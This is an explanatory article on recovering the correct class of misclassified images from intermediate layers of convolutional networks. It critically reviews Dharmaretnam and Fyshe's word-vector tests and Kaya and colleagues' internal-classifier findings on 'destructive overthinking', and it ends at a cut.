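# Recovering the correct class of misclassified images from the intermediate layers of a convolutional network

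## What does it mean for a layer to hold a class that the output missed?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "container ship". A convolutional neural network does this in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. When the network returns the wrong class, at least some methods of reading the numbers at an intermediate layer sometimes still give the right one. A 2018 study reported this effect. Whether such a layer "holds" the right class depends partly on how networks work and partly on what "holds" means.

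### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a list of numbers, with three brightness values for each pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical layer, which slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter is a grid of weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so a filter gives a large result wherever its pattern occurs. The layer then replaces every negative result with zero. It often then shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which is called max pooling.

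In their network, the first layer turns a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 150,000 numbers, into 96 maps of 55 by 55. The fifth layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image is the image's hidden representation at that layer. The fifth layer's output passes through two more layers, in which every output depends on every input, and then reaches the final classifier. The classifier has one set of weights per class. It multiplies the last hidden representation by each set and adds up the products to get a score for that class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

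The network learns its filters from labelled images, in this case 1.3 million of them from 1,000 classes. Training compares the output probabilities with the labels and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the labelled class more probable. Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of the trained layers back into pixels to see which patterns caused it. The second layer responded to corners and to edges with particular colours, and the third to textures such as mesh or printed text. In the fourth they found maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and in the fifth, maps for whole objects in varying poses. So some values inside the network track dog faces well before the network outputs probabilities for each breed.

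Later networks are much deeper, but simply stacking more layers can make a network less accurate. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18 (28.5% against 27.9%). The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. They fixed this with residual connections, in which a block of layers takes an input x, computes some function F(x), and passes on the sum F(x) + x. If changing the input wouldn't help, the block can pass it on nearly unchanged by keeping F close to zero. With these connections, the 34-layer network had an error rate of 25.0%, against 27.9% for the 18-layer one.

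A residual block adds its output to its input, so it adjusts the existing representation, whereas a plain block would have to rebuild it. He and colleagues found that each layer made smaller adjustments in their deeper residual networks. Evidence for a class that appears in an early layer can therefore reach the end of the network fairly directly, but a later block can add a term that cancels it. The sum alone doesn't show which block contributed which part.

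### When the output counts as wrong

Most of the relevant experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or smaller datasets of the same kind. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the predicted class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the labelled class is among the five highest scores. Researchers often report the corresponding error rates, which are 100% minus the accuracy.

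Top-1 error is much higher than top-5 error. For VGG-16, a widely used plain network, He and colleagues report 28.07% and 9.33%. The labelled class therefore ranks second to fifth for 18.74% of all images, or two thirds of those the network misclassified. For ResNet-50, a residual network of 50 layers, the errors are 22.85% and 6.71%, and the share is 71%. In most cases, then, the class that the output "missed" is among the final classifier's five highest-ranked classes and can be found there without looking at the intermediate layers.

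Some of these misses are also not really mistakes, because an ImageNet label names one class while a photograph may show several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the competition allowed five guesses so that an algorithm could name an unlabelled object in the image without being penalised. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) used human annotators to identify images where the top prediction and the label, which was elsewhere in the top five, named different objects that were both in the picture. One of Zeiler and Fergus's test images, for example, shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network answered "Pomeranian", but it answered "tennis ball" when a grey square covered the dog's face. If the label had been "tennis ball", the original answer would have counted as an error, and finding evidence of a ball in some layer would not have been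 surprising. "Correct class" can only mean the class on the label, even when the label is faulty.

### Three ways to read a layer

A readout is any rule that turns a hidden representation into a class or a ranking of classes. The final classifier is a readout, but it fits only the last hidden representation. In ResNet-50, the first blocks produce 56 by 56 maps with 256 channels, while the last block produces 7 by 7 maps with 2,048 channels, so weights made for one cannot be applied to the other. An intermediate layer therefore needs its own readout, and researchers have used three kinds.

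The simplest readout measures how closely the new image's hidden representation points in the same direction as those of reference images whose classes are known. A similar readout measures distance, either to the average representation of each class or to the nearest individual training images, and picks the closest class. Neither has weights to fit, but both need labelled images as reference points. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language research, suggests using readouts without trained parameters where possible, because they leave less doubt about what the readout itself has learned.

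The remaining kind is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled hidden representations while the network stays fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave their probes the same form as the final classifier, with one set of weights per class followed by softmax. Early layers can produce hundreds of thousands or even millions of numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio first reduced the size of the representation. For ResNet-50, they did this by pooling each channel over all positions. A probe's input is therefore often a condensed version of the layer.

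Different readouts of the same representation can predict different classes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an image labelled A has the hidden representation (1.0, 0.8), and the only other class is B. The final classifier scores A as 1 times the first number and B as 1.5 times the second, so B wins by 1.2 to 1.0. But the representation is closer to the average for class A, (1.2, 0.6), than to the average for class B, (0.2, 1.2). A probe trained on the same representations might learn a weight of 1 for each number, in which case A would win by 1.0 to 0.8.

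| Readout | Class A | Class B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier (score) | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Similarity of direction to the class average (cosine, 1 is identical) | 0.98 | 0.74 | A |
| Distance to the class average (smaller is better) | 0.28 | 0.89 | A |
| Probe with weights of 1 (score) | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

The final classifier uses the same two numbers as the other rules, but the rules draw the line between the classes in different places. When the second number is 0.8, the nearest average is A if the first number exceeds 0.64, while the final classifier chooses A only if it exceeds 1.2. The image's first number is 1.0, so its nearest average is A but the final classifier chooses B. If the image's label were B, the rules would give the same answers, but the final classifier would be right and the other three wrong.

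### Present, usable, used

The claim that a layer holds the right class can mean three things. The weakest is that the information is present, so that with unlimited computing power one could predict the class from the representation better than by guessing. A stronger claim is that the information is usable, meaning that a simple readout can extract it. A third is that the network itself uses the information in computing its output.

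It is no surprise that an early layer contains information about the correct class, so the other two claims are the interesting ones. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing a signal cannot add information to it. A layer computes its numbers from the image alone, so it cannot contain more information about the class than the image does. The same holds from each layer to the next, so in a plain stack of layers, any class information that survives to the end must have been in every earlier layer. The inequality concerns averages over many images, so it does not settle what information was available for one particular photograph.

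Usable information, by contrast, depends on the form the information takes. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger only from the photograph. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They define usable information relative to the family of predictors allowed, and under this definition computation can create usable information.

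Networks make class information easier for a linear probe to extract as depth increases. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at successive points in ResNet-50 and recorded how often each one misclassified ImageNet images. The error was 99% on the raw pixels, barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. It fell to 94% after the first residual block, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the last of sixteen. The total information about the class cannot increase from layer to layer, but the part a linear probe could extract grew almost without interruption. An intermediate layer that gives a simple readout the right class when the final classifier fails is an exception to this trend, which makes it worth studying. A failed readout is much weaker evidence about what a layer holds, because the information may be there in a form the readout cannot use.

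Whether the network uses the information is harder to establish than either. Belinkov points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, and that the probe's success shows a correlation between a representation and a label, not that the network relies on the same information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that a representation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. If the representation in the example had a third number, 1 for images of class A and 0 for images of class B, and the final classifier gave it a weight of zero, a probe would classify every image correctly while the network kept making the same mistakes.

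We can test whether the final classifier uses a piece of information by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. Setting the third number to zero changes no score, so the classifier does not use it. Setting the first number to zero lowers the score of A from 1.0 to 0, so the classifier does use it, and the correct class lost because the evidence for B outweighed it. These are different faults, but a probe would succeed in both cases. The test is less conclusive in a real network. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove the information is unused, since the same information may reach the output by another path, and that trying to erase one property can damage others.

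The experiments that Belinkov reviews, all on language models, gave mixed evidence on whether a model uses the information a probe can read. In one, nudging the representations in the direction a probe indicated improved the model's handling of subject-verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes could read very well did not necessarily harm the model's performance much. Zeiler and Fergus offer a suggestive example for images. In a photograph of a car, the most active map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the class scores depended mostly on the wheel. This is only one picture, but it shows that the most prominent feature in a layer need not be the one that most affects the output.

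### Pairwise and full recovery

Studies also differ in what they count as recovering the correct class. Pairwise recovery requires only that the readout rank the correct class above the wrongly predicted one. Full recovery requires the readout to rank the correct class first among all classes. Full recovery implies pairwise recovery, but the converse can easily be false. The example can be extended with a class C whose average representation is (0.9, 0.9) and to which the final classifier gives a low score. The image at (1.0, 0.8) is still much closer to A than to B, so it still counts as a pairwise recovery. But it is even closer to C, at a distance of 0.14, so a readout that compared all three classes would choose C, which is also wrong.

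With 1,000 classes, pairwise recovery is a much weaker standard than ranking the correct class first. Random guessing achieves it half the time, and a readout can achieve it while ranking the correct class 500th, as long as the wrong class that the network output ranks lower. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) used the stricter standard. They attached small classifiers to intermediate layers, and each classifier had to choose among all 10, 100 or 200 classes in its dataset. A pairwise comparison also requires knowing the correct class in advance, so it cannot be used to find that class, whereas a readout over all classes can run on unlabelled images.

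## What did the original experiment find, and did it hold up?

The claim that an intermediate layer can hold the correct class of an image the network misclassified comes from a five-page conference paper, *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information* (Dharmaretnam and Fyshe, 2018). Dharmaretnam and Fyshe mainly studied whether networks that learn from photographs and models that learn from text relate concepts to one another in similar ways, and found that they do. Near the end of the paper, they adapted their method to 36 photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, which are the original evidence for the effect.

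### Comparing photographs with words

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A model learns it from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts, such as "boat" and "ship", get similar vectors. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe used four sets of word vectors. The Skip-gram vectors, with 300 numbers per word, come from a network that learned to predict nearby words in Google News. The GloVe vectors, also 300 numbers long, come from counts of which words occur together in Wikipedia and a second large collection of English text. The third set comes from a network that predicts the next word in transcripts of broadcast news, and the fourth comes from a model that places German and English words in one shared space.

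Dharmaretnam and Fyshe used three image networks already trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, whose blocks apply filters of several sizes in parallel. Many ImageNet classes have names like "German short-haired pointer", which a word model may not contain, so they kept only the 166 classes they could match in all four word models. For each class they drew five images at random from ImageNet's validation set, 830 in all, and divided them into five sets with one image per class.

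We can compare a word vector with a hidden representation by comparing their patterns of similarity to other classes. We can't compare them directly because they have different lengths and their numbers mean different things. The vector for "lion", for example, has some correlation with the vector for "tiger", a lower one with "toaster", and so on through the other classes, which gives a list with one number per class. Correlating the hidden representation of a lion photograph with those of photographs of a tiger, a toaster and the rest gives a second list of the same length and in the same order. If the network relates concepts much as the text model does, the two lists should be similar.

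### The 2 vs. 2 test

The method comes from research on brain scans, where scientists had used it to match recorded brain activity with words. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe chose this pairwise method because it shows which concepts match well or badly, which they needed to study individual mistakes. A simpler technique would have compared the two full tables of similarities and returned one overall number.

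The test takes two concepts at a time. Call their lists in word space w₁ and w₂, and their lists in image space i₁ and i₂. Each list leaves out the entries for the two concepts themselves, so with 166 concepts it contains 164 numbers. The pair passes if

corr(w₁, i₁) + corr(w₂, i₂) > corr(w₁, i₂) + corr(w₂, i₁),

that is, if matching each word with its own image gives a higher total correlation than swapping them. Guessing would pass half the time. The 166 concepts form 13,695 pairs, and Dharmaretnam and Fyshe ran every pair at each layer they studied, separately for each of the five image sets, and averaged the five results.

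Each concept appears in 165 of the 13,695 pairs, so the pairs are not independent trials. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe used a permutation test to account for this. They shuffled the concepts in one of the two spaces, so that words no longer lined up with their own images, and reran the whole analysis to see what accuracies chance alone produces.

Accuracy generally rose with depth and peaked late in every network:

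| Network | Highest 2 vs. 2 accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94% | Last layer |
| ResNet-50 | 93% | Last layer |
| Inception-v3 | 90% | "Mixed9", several layers before the final classifier |

The choice of word vectors made little difference. Three of the four sets gave almost the same results, while the vectors from the broadcast-news network scored about 5% lower in the early layers and 10% lower in the highest ones. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe then used only Skip-gram.

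Dharmaretnam and Fyshe were surprised that even the first layer of VGG-16 beat chance (p < 0.001). A first layer responds to edges and patches of colour, so it can hardly distinguish a lion from a tiger. The matched correlations in that layer were only slightly higher than the mismatched ones, and their supplement shows the matched correlations growing with depth while the mismatched ones stay about level. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe suggest that man-made things have more straight lines and natural things more curves, which would be enough to tell some pairs apart. A layer can therefore pass this kind of test, including the version they built for misclassified images, on quite crude visual evidence.

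### The 1 vs. 2 test

The 1 vs. 2 test compares the hidden representation of a misclassified image with two words, the correct class and the predicted class, and checks which word's pattern of similarities is closer to the image's. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe took one of their five sets of 166 images and selected the 36 that VGG-16 had assigned to a wrong class that had its own word vector. They used the images in the set that VGG-16 had classified correctly as reference points.

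At each layer, the test makes a list of correlations between the misclassified image's hidden representation and those of the reference images. It makes a second list by correlating the correct class's word vector with the word vectors for the same reference concepts, and a third in the same way for the predicted class. The image passes if its list correlates more strongly with the correct class's list than with the predicted class's.

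Here is an example with invented numbers and only four reference concepts. The photograph shows a lion and the network has answered "stove".

| | Tiger | Hen | Toaster | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image at this layer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Word "lion" (correct class) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Word "stove" (predicted class) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Correlating two rows starts with subtracting each row's average from its entries. The image's row becomes (0.3, 0.2, −0.2, −0.3), the row for "lion" becomes (0.35, 0.05, −0.15, −0.25), and the row for "stove" becomes (−0.25, −0.15, 0.25, 0.15). Multiplying the image's row by the row for "lion", entry by entry, and adding the products gives 0.22. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares, √(0.26 × 0.21) ≈ 0.234, gives a correlation of about 0.94. For "stove", the products add up to −0.20 and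 the divisor is √(0.26 × 0.17) ≈ 0.210, so the correlation is about −0.95. With these two correlations, the image passes.

The image passed because, at this layer, it was more similar to the animals than to the kitchen objects. The calculation did not require it to resemble a lion in particular, and the word "bear" might have worked equally well. The test therefore measures only pairwise recovery. It has no weights to fit, so a pass cannot come from a probe that learned the task from labelled images.

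### What 36 images can bear

Dharmaretnam and Fyshe found that misclassified images were significantly closer to the correct class than to the predicted one in two layers of VGG-16, B4C1 and B5C1. These are the first convolutional layers of the fourth and fifth of the network's five blocks. They reported a single p-value for the result, 0.048. The difference disappeared at the last fully connected layer. They concluded that, for at least some of the misclassified images, the hidden representations contain the information needed for the correct prediction but the classification layer does not use it. They summarized this in the abstract by writing that the correct class "can be recovered in intermediate layers".

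Dharmaretnam and Fyshe plot the accuracies but do not list the number of images that passed, so we estimate it roughly with a simple model. If each of the 36 images had a 50% chance of passing, 18 would pass on average. At least 23 would pass 6.6% of the time and at least 24 would pass 3.3% of the time, so a layer needs about 24 passes, or two thirds of the images, to reach the usual 5% level. Even then, the correct class may not have left a trace in all 24. We would also expect 24 passes if 12 images carried evidence strong enough to pass every time and the other 24 passed half the time by luck, and the test could not identify which 12 carried the evidence.

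The number of layers that may have been tested is a bigger problem. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional and two fully connected layers before the final classifier. If Dharmaretnam and Fyshe tested all 15 and the layers were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one reached the 5% level by luck, and a 17% chance that two or more did. The simplest correction divides 5% by 15, and under the coin-flip model a layer would then need 27 passes. The short paper doesn't state whether 0.048 is a corrected value. If it is the raw value for each layer, neither layer would be significant after this correction.

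The layers are far from independent, because each computes its numbers from the layer before and the same 36 images pass through all of them. The 54% and 17% are therefore only rough guides. The dependence also means that a real signal should show up in runs of neighbouring layers, but Dharmaretnam and Fyshe list B4C1 and B5C1 as significant and not B4C2 or B4C3, which lie between them. Those two layers may have fallen just short, which could easily happen with 36 images, but a noisy curve that crosses a threshold twice would also produce roughly this pattern.

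The experiment could also have included the 664 images of the same classes in the other four sets. If VGG-16 had misclassified these at a similar rate, there would have been about 180 usable errors instead of 36, and the accuracy needed for significance in a single layer would have fallen from 67% to 57%.

The claim that the classification layer does not use the information also goes beyond the experiment, because Dharmaretnam and Fyshe did not change a hidden representation to see whether the output would change. It is doubtful as a general description too, since VGG-16 ranks the labelled class among its top five for two thirds of its errors. In those cases the classifier probably detected evidence for the correct class but more for another.

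### A larger test of the same network

*A Study of Semantics Across Different Representations of Language* (Dharmaretnam, 2018), a master's thesis that Fyshe supervised, repeated the test on a larger scale the same year. It matched 553 ImageNet classes, rather than 166, with word vectors, used 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified concepts as reference points, and extended the 1 vs. 2 test to ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

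The original experiment also corrected for the number of layers tested. To get a p-value for each layer, Dharmaretnam repeated the test 1,000 times with randomly chosen words in place of the correct and predicted classes, and counted how often these random versions scored higher than the real one. Dharmaretnam then applied a false discovery rate correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. The correction sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 5% × k/m. With 15 layers, the threshold is 0.0033 for the smallest p-value, 0.0067 for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. Two layers with raw p-values of 0.048 would therefore fail unless all the others were also below 0.05.

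Dharmaretnam used the lenient version of this correction on the grounds that the tests at different layers are independent, but they are not, for the reasons above. The lenient version is also valid when the tests are positively correlated, which seems likely here, so the choice may be harmless. With 15 layers, the strict version, which makes no assumption about how the tests are related, would lower every threshold by a factor of about 3.3.

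| | Dharmaretnam and Fyshe | Dharmaretnam |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 166 | 553 |
| VGG-16 errors tested | 36 | Not given |
| Correction for testing many layers | Not stated | False discovery rate, 5% |
| Significant in VGG-16 | B4C1 and B5C1 | Blocks 3 and 4, fully connected layers |
| ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 | Not reported | Nothing significant |

The thesis supports the main finding, since some layers of VGG-16 still favoured the correct class in a larger sample and after a correction. This is better evidence than the p-value of 0.048. But the two experiments both found the effect only in block 4. The thesis also found it in block 3, but not in block 5, which contains one of the two layers reported in the short paper.

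The fully connected layers matter most for the interpretation. In the short paper, the effect vanished at the last of them, and Dharmaretnam and Fyshe took this to be where the mistake arose. The thesis, however, found a significant effect in the two fully connected layers before the final classifier. If that is right, the correct class still had an advantage, by this measure, in the final classifier's input, so the later layers had not removed it. The word-vector test and the final classifier would then be two readouts that draw the line between classes in different places, as in the invented example with classes A and B. Dharmaretnam offers another explanation for some of these cases, which is that the photograph shows both objects, such as a washing machine and a tabby cat.

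The larger sample also allows a smaller effect to reach significance. At the error rate that He and colleagues report for VGG-16, a set of 553 images would contain about 155 misclassified images, or slightly fewer excluding those whose predicted class has no word vector. With that many, a single layer needs to pass only about 57% of them to reach the 5% significance level before any correction. The thesis therefore makes it more likely that the effect exists, but the effect could be smaller than the short paper suggests.

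Random words are also not an ideal comparison. They show how often an arbitrary pair of words would do as well, but they do not rule out that the correct words would have beaten the predicted words for almost any image. This could happen, for instance, if the correct classes were more typical objects whose pattern of similarities fits many photographs. Keeping each pair of words together and shuffling the images would have tested this.

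### Why two networks showed nothing

No layer of ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 gave a significant result. Dharmaretnam infers that these networks, unlike VGG-16, have no layer containing the information needed for the correct decision, but this does not follow from the result.

ResNet-50's last hidden representation must hold some information about the labelled class of misclassified images, because the network ranks that class in its top five for most of its errors. The 1 vs. 2 test is also a limited way to detect such information. *Words as a window* (Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe, 2021) acknowledges that a method based entirely on correlation detects only linear relationships.

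The correction for testing many layers was probably also stricter for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, because the thesis studied 49 layers in the first and 94 in the second, against 15 in VGG-16. If the correction covered all of them, an effect confined to one layer would need a p-value of 0.0033 or less in VGG-16, about 0.0010 in ResNet-50 and about 0.0005 in Inception-v3. With 1,000 random repetitions, p-values come in steps of 0.001, so a lone layer in Inception-v3 could qualify only if no repetition scored higher. Many of the extra layers were also poor places to look for the correct class. In ResNet-50, 32 of the 49 lie inside a residual block, before the block adds its adjustment to its input. Dharmaretnam found that 2 vs. 2 accuracy was always lower inside a block than just before or after it.

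Dharmaretnam also offers a better explanation, that ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 may make milder mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information is absent. When a network mistakes a catamaran for a trimaran, the two words have similar vectors and therefore similar patterns of correlation with everything else, so the 1 vs. 2 test has little basis for telling them apart. VGG-16, by contrast, mistook a swing for a prison, and the vectors for those words are almost unrelated (cosine similarity 0.02).

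The lion example shows how this can happen. If the network had answered "leopard" instead of "stove", and the row for "leopard" were (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the image's hidden representation and its 0.94 correlation with "lion" would be unchanged. But its correlation with "leopard" would be 0.999, so the image would fail.

In the thesis, Dharmaretnam supported this explanation with a few hand-picked images. The 2021 article added averages over all of each network's mistakes. The mean cosine similarity between the correct and the predicted word was 0.22 for VGG-16, 0.27 for Inception-v3 and 0.29 for ResNet-50. This order fits the explanation, but VGG-16 is only 0.05 and 0.07 below the other two. Dharmaretnam and colleagues do not report how widely the similarities vary within each network, so it is unclear whether differences of this size could make a significant result disappear. Neither the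 thesis nor the article compares the networks on mistakes of equal similarity or reports whether VGG-16's passes come mostly from the mistakes with the lowest similarity, either of which would be a more direct check.

If milder mistakes are the reason, the positive result for VGG-16 also shows less than it seemed to. The test would then work mainly when the correct and predicted classes are very different in meaning, and in those cases a layer can pass by separating broad categories, such as animals from appliances. That would still be evidence against the network's answer, but not enough to identify the correct class.

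### After 2018

In their 2021 article, Dharmaretnam and colleagues do not report whether the 2018 result for ordinary mistakes by VGG-16 held up. They extend the 2 vs. 2 test to more word models, follow its results through the training of another network, and repeat the hand-picked examples of mistakes. But they report the 1 vs. 2 test only for Inception-v3 and only for adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly on purpose to make a network give a chosen wrong answer. The test result again stayed near 50% in most layers when the chosen class was the one most similar in meaning to the correct class, which gives some indirect support to the explanation based on milder mistakes.

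A brief literature search found no replication of that result by another group, though a longer search might. The thesis is not an independent check, because it shares an author, a network, word vectors and a source of images with the short paper. A proper replication would be easy, since the trained networks, the word vectors and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are all available to researchers. VGG-16 misclassifies about 14,000 of those images, which is enough to choose the layers on one half of the mistakes and test them on the other, and to report results separately for pairs of classes that are close in meaning and pairs that are not.

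## How often is the right class predicted before the last layer?

The 1 vs. 2 test measures only pairwise recovery, whereas Kaya and colleagues measured full recovery. Their most detailed case is again VGG-16, here trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. For about two in five of the images that VGG-16 misclassified, at least one classifier at an earlier layer predicted the right class.

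### Classifiers inside the network

Kaya and colleagues call their small classifiers internal classifiers. Each one pools the layer's maps down to at most 4 by 4 numbers per map, then applies one set of weights per class. They left out convolutional layers, which would probably have made the classifiers more accurate, because they wanted to observe how the network's own predictions develop, with as little interference from the classifiers as possible.

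Kaya and colleagues added six internal classifiers to each network. They placed them after the layers where the running total of arithmetic operations is closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of what the network needs for one image. Each image therefore gets seven predictions, six internal and one final.

They trained the classifiers in two ways. In the first, they froze all the weights of a finished network and trained only the internal classifiers, for 25 passes through the training images. This left the network's final predictions unchanged, so the internal classifiers served only as probes. In the second, they trained the network and its internal classifiers together from scratch, minimizing a weighted sum of all seven losses. The weight of each internal classifier's loss started at 0.01 and rose to the share of the network's computation needed to reach that classifier, which was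 about 0.15 for the first and about 0.9 for the sixth.

Only the frozen version can be used to study the original network. Joint training adjusts the early layers to make the classifiers placed there more accurate, so a correct prediction at one of those layers may exist only because of that training. In a frozen Wide ResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer, the best internal classifier reached 54.6% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, below the network's own 60.3%. With joint training, the best internal classifier reached 62.2%.

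### What VGG-16 had right and then got wrong

For the detailed case, Kaya and colleagues froze a VGG-16 that misclassified 41% of the test images. They then recorded the first classifier to get each image right. The figures in the table are percentages of the whole test set.

| Classifier | Share of the computation | First right here | Of these, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal 1 | 15% | 24 | 3 |
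| Internal 2 | 30% | 15 | 4 |
| Internal 3 | 45% | 14 | 3 |
| Internal 4 | 60% | 6 | 2 |
| Internal 5 | 75% | 8 | 3 |
| Internal 6 | 90% | 4 | 1 |
| Final | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| None | | 25 | |

The last column adds up to 16, so for 16% of the images, at least one internal classifier predicts the correct class but the final classifier gets it wrong. Kaya and colleagues call this destructive overthinking. These images make up 39% of the network's errors (16 out of 41). Adding them to the 59% that the network gets right gives a cumulative accuracy of 75%, the share of images that at least one of the seven classifiers gets right.

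Cumulative accuracy is calculated by using each image's label to choose which of the seven predictions to count. Without the label, one would need another way to know which prediction to trust, so this result alone does not let anyone use VGG-16 at 75% accuracy.

The table shows when a classifier first predicted the right class, but not when later classifiers stopped predicting it. Some of the losses come very late. The sixth internal classifier, reached after 90% of the computation, got 59.3% of the images right, and the final classifier got 58.6%. The final classifier's total was lower even though it got about 4% right that no internal classifier had, so it must have missed at least 4% that the sixth had right. That is about a quarter or more of the 16 points. Kaya and colleagues found only 46 images that the first internal classifier alone got right. The first row contains roughly 300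 images that VGG-16 finally misclassified, so for most of those at least one later internal classifier was also right.

Both facts count against the idea that an early layer encodes the correct class and the next few layers destroy that information. The correct prediction may be lost between the sixth classifier and the final one without much change in the representation, because two classifiers that learn separately will disagree about some images anyway. It is a separate question how much of the 39% a fair baseline would produce.

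### Harder datasets, smaller shares

Kaya and colleagues also measured the gap between cumulative and original accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The gap was 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. They used four networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, a Wide ResNet and MobileNet) but don't state how they combined the results or which kind of training the figures come from. The figures are probably averages, since VGG-16 alone has a gap of 16 points on Tiny ImageNet.

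If they are averages over the four networks, we can compare them with the networks' average error rates, which were about 7.5%, 30% and 42% before any modification. The images that some internal classifier had right then make up roughly 53% of the errors on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on Tiny ImageNet. (The first is the least certain. A gap of 4 points could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 before rounding, which gives 47% to 60%.)

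Kaya and colleagues report that an earlier layer predicts the right class in "up to 50%" of a network's errors. By this calculation, the 50% comes from the easiest dataset, where it amounts to about four images in a hundred. On harder datasets, the effect occurs in more images but in a smaller share of the errors. One plausible reason for the smaller share is the number of classes, because a weak classifier picks the right class by luck far more often with ten options than with 200.

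### How accuracy rises while single images go wrong

These losses seem to conflict with Alain and Bengio's earlier finding that classes become easier to separate with a linear probe as depth increases. In ResNet-50, the probe error fell at every one of the sixteen blocks except one, where it rose from 76% to 77%. They found nearly the same steady improvement in Inception-v3, with probes that used 1,000 randomly chosen values from each layer. This regularity surprised them because training directly pushes only the last layer to separate the classes.

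But these are averages over images, so the change in accuracy from one layer to the next is only the share of images gained (newly classified correctly) minus the share lost (no longer classified correctly). Between the fifteenth and sixteenth blocks of ResNet-50, for example, the probe error fell from 39% to 31%. The later probe could have gained 8% of the images and lost none, or gained 20% and lost 12%. At the extreme, it could have gained all 39% that the earlier probe got wrong and lost 31% that the earlier probe got right. Alain and Bengio do not follow individual images, so their result is compatible with anything from no destructive overthinking to a great deal of it.

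Researchers often call an internal classifier an exit because the network can stop there and return an answer to save time.

| Number of images | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
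| **Total right** | **4** | **6** | **7** | **8** |

Accuracy rises at every step, but the predictions for two of the ten images change from right to wrong at some point. One of them is right again by the last layer. The other is a case of destructive overthinking, which therefore affects 10% of the images and accounts for half of the final errors. Cumulative accuracy is 90%. Because these figures all describe the same ten images, it matters which figure a study reports.

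### Counting the avoidable mistakes

Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, gave the share of errors a name, hindsight improvability. Of the images that a given exit gets wrong, it is the fraction that at least one earlier exit got right. If C is the set of images an exit classifies correctly, the value for exit m is

HIₘ = |images not in Cₘ but in at least one of C₁, …, Cₘ₋₁| / |images not in Cₘ|.

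In the ten-image example, exit 3 misclassifies three images, two of which an earlier exit classified correctly, so exit 3's hindsight improvability is 67%. The final classifier's is 50%. The 39% above is the hindsight improvability of the final classifier in Kaya and colleagues' VGG-16.

Wołczyk and colleagues also used frozen networks, which they trained following Kaya and colleagues' set-up. They report that ResNet-56 could avoid about 57% of its errors on Tiny ImageNet by making full use of the earlier exits. For VGG-16 they give "over 60%", but they equate this with a rise in accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%, which would remove only 40% of the errors (11.4 of 28.5 points). Avoiding 60% of the errors would have raised the accuracy to about 88.6%. One of the figures must be wrong or refer to something else, and the 40% is closer to what Kaya and colleagues found.

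The 57% figure is harder to dismiss. ResNet-56 was right on 53.9% of the Tiny ImageNet images in these experiments, so 57% of its errors would be about 26 points, nearly twice the gap that Kaya and colleagues give for the dataset. Two differences in method tend to raise the figure. Wołczyk and colleagues attached an exit after each of ResNet-56's 27 blocks, so there were many more than six exits. Cumulative accuracy can only rise as exits are added, because an image counts as correct if any exit classifies it correctly. Their exits also included a convolutional layer, so each could compute new features instead of only using those the network had computed. A right answer from such an exit is therefore weaker evidence of what the frozen layer already made available.

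This makes it difficult to give a single rate of destructive overthinking, even for one network on one dataset. The rate depends on how many exits there are, where they are and how powerful they are, so it is almost meaningless without those details.

### When the exits are part of the training

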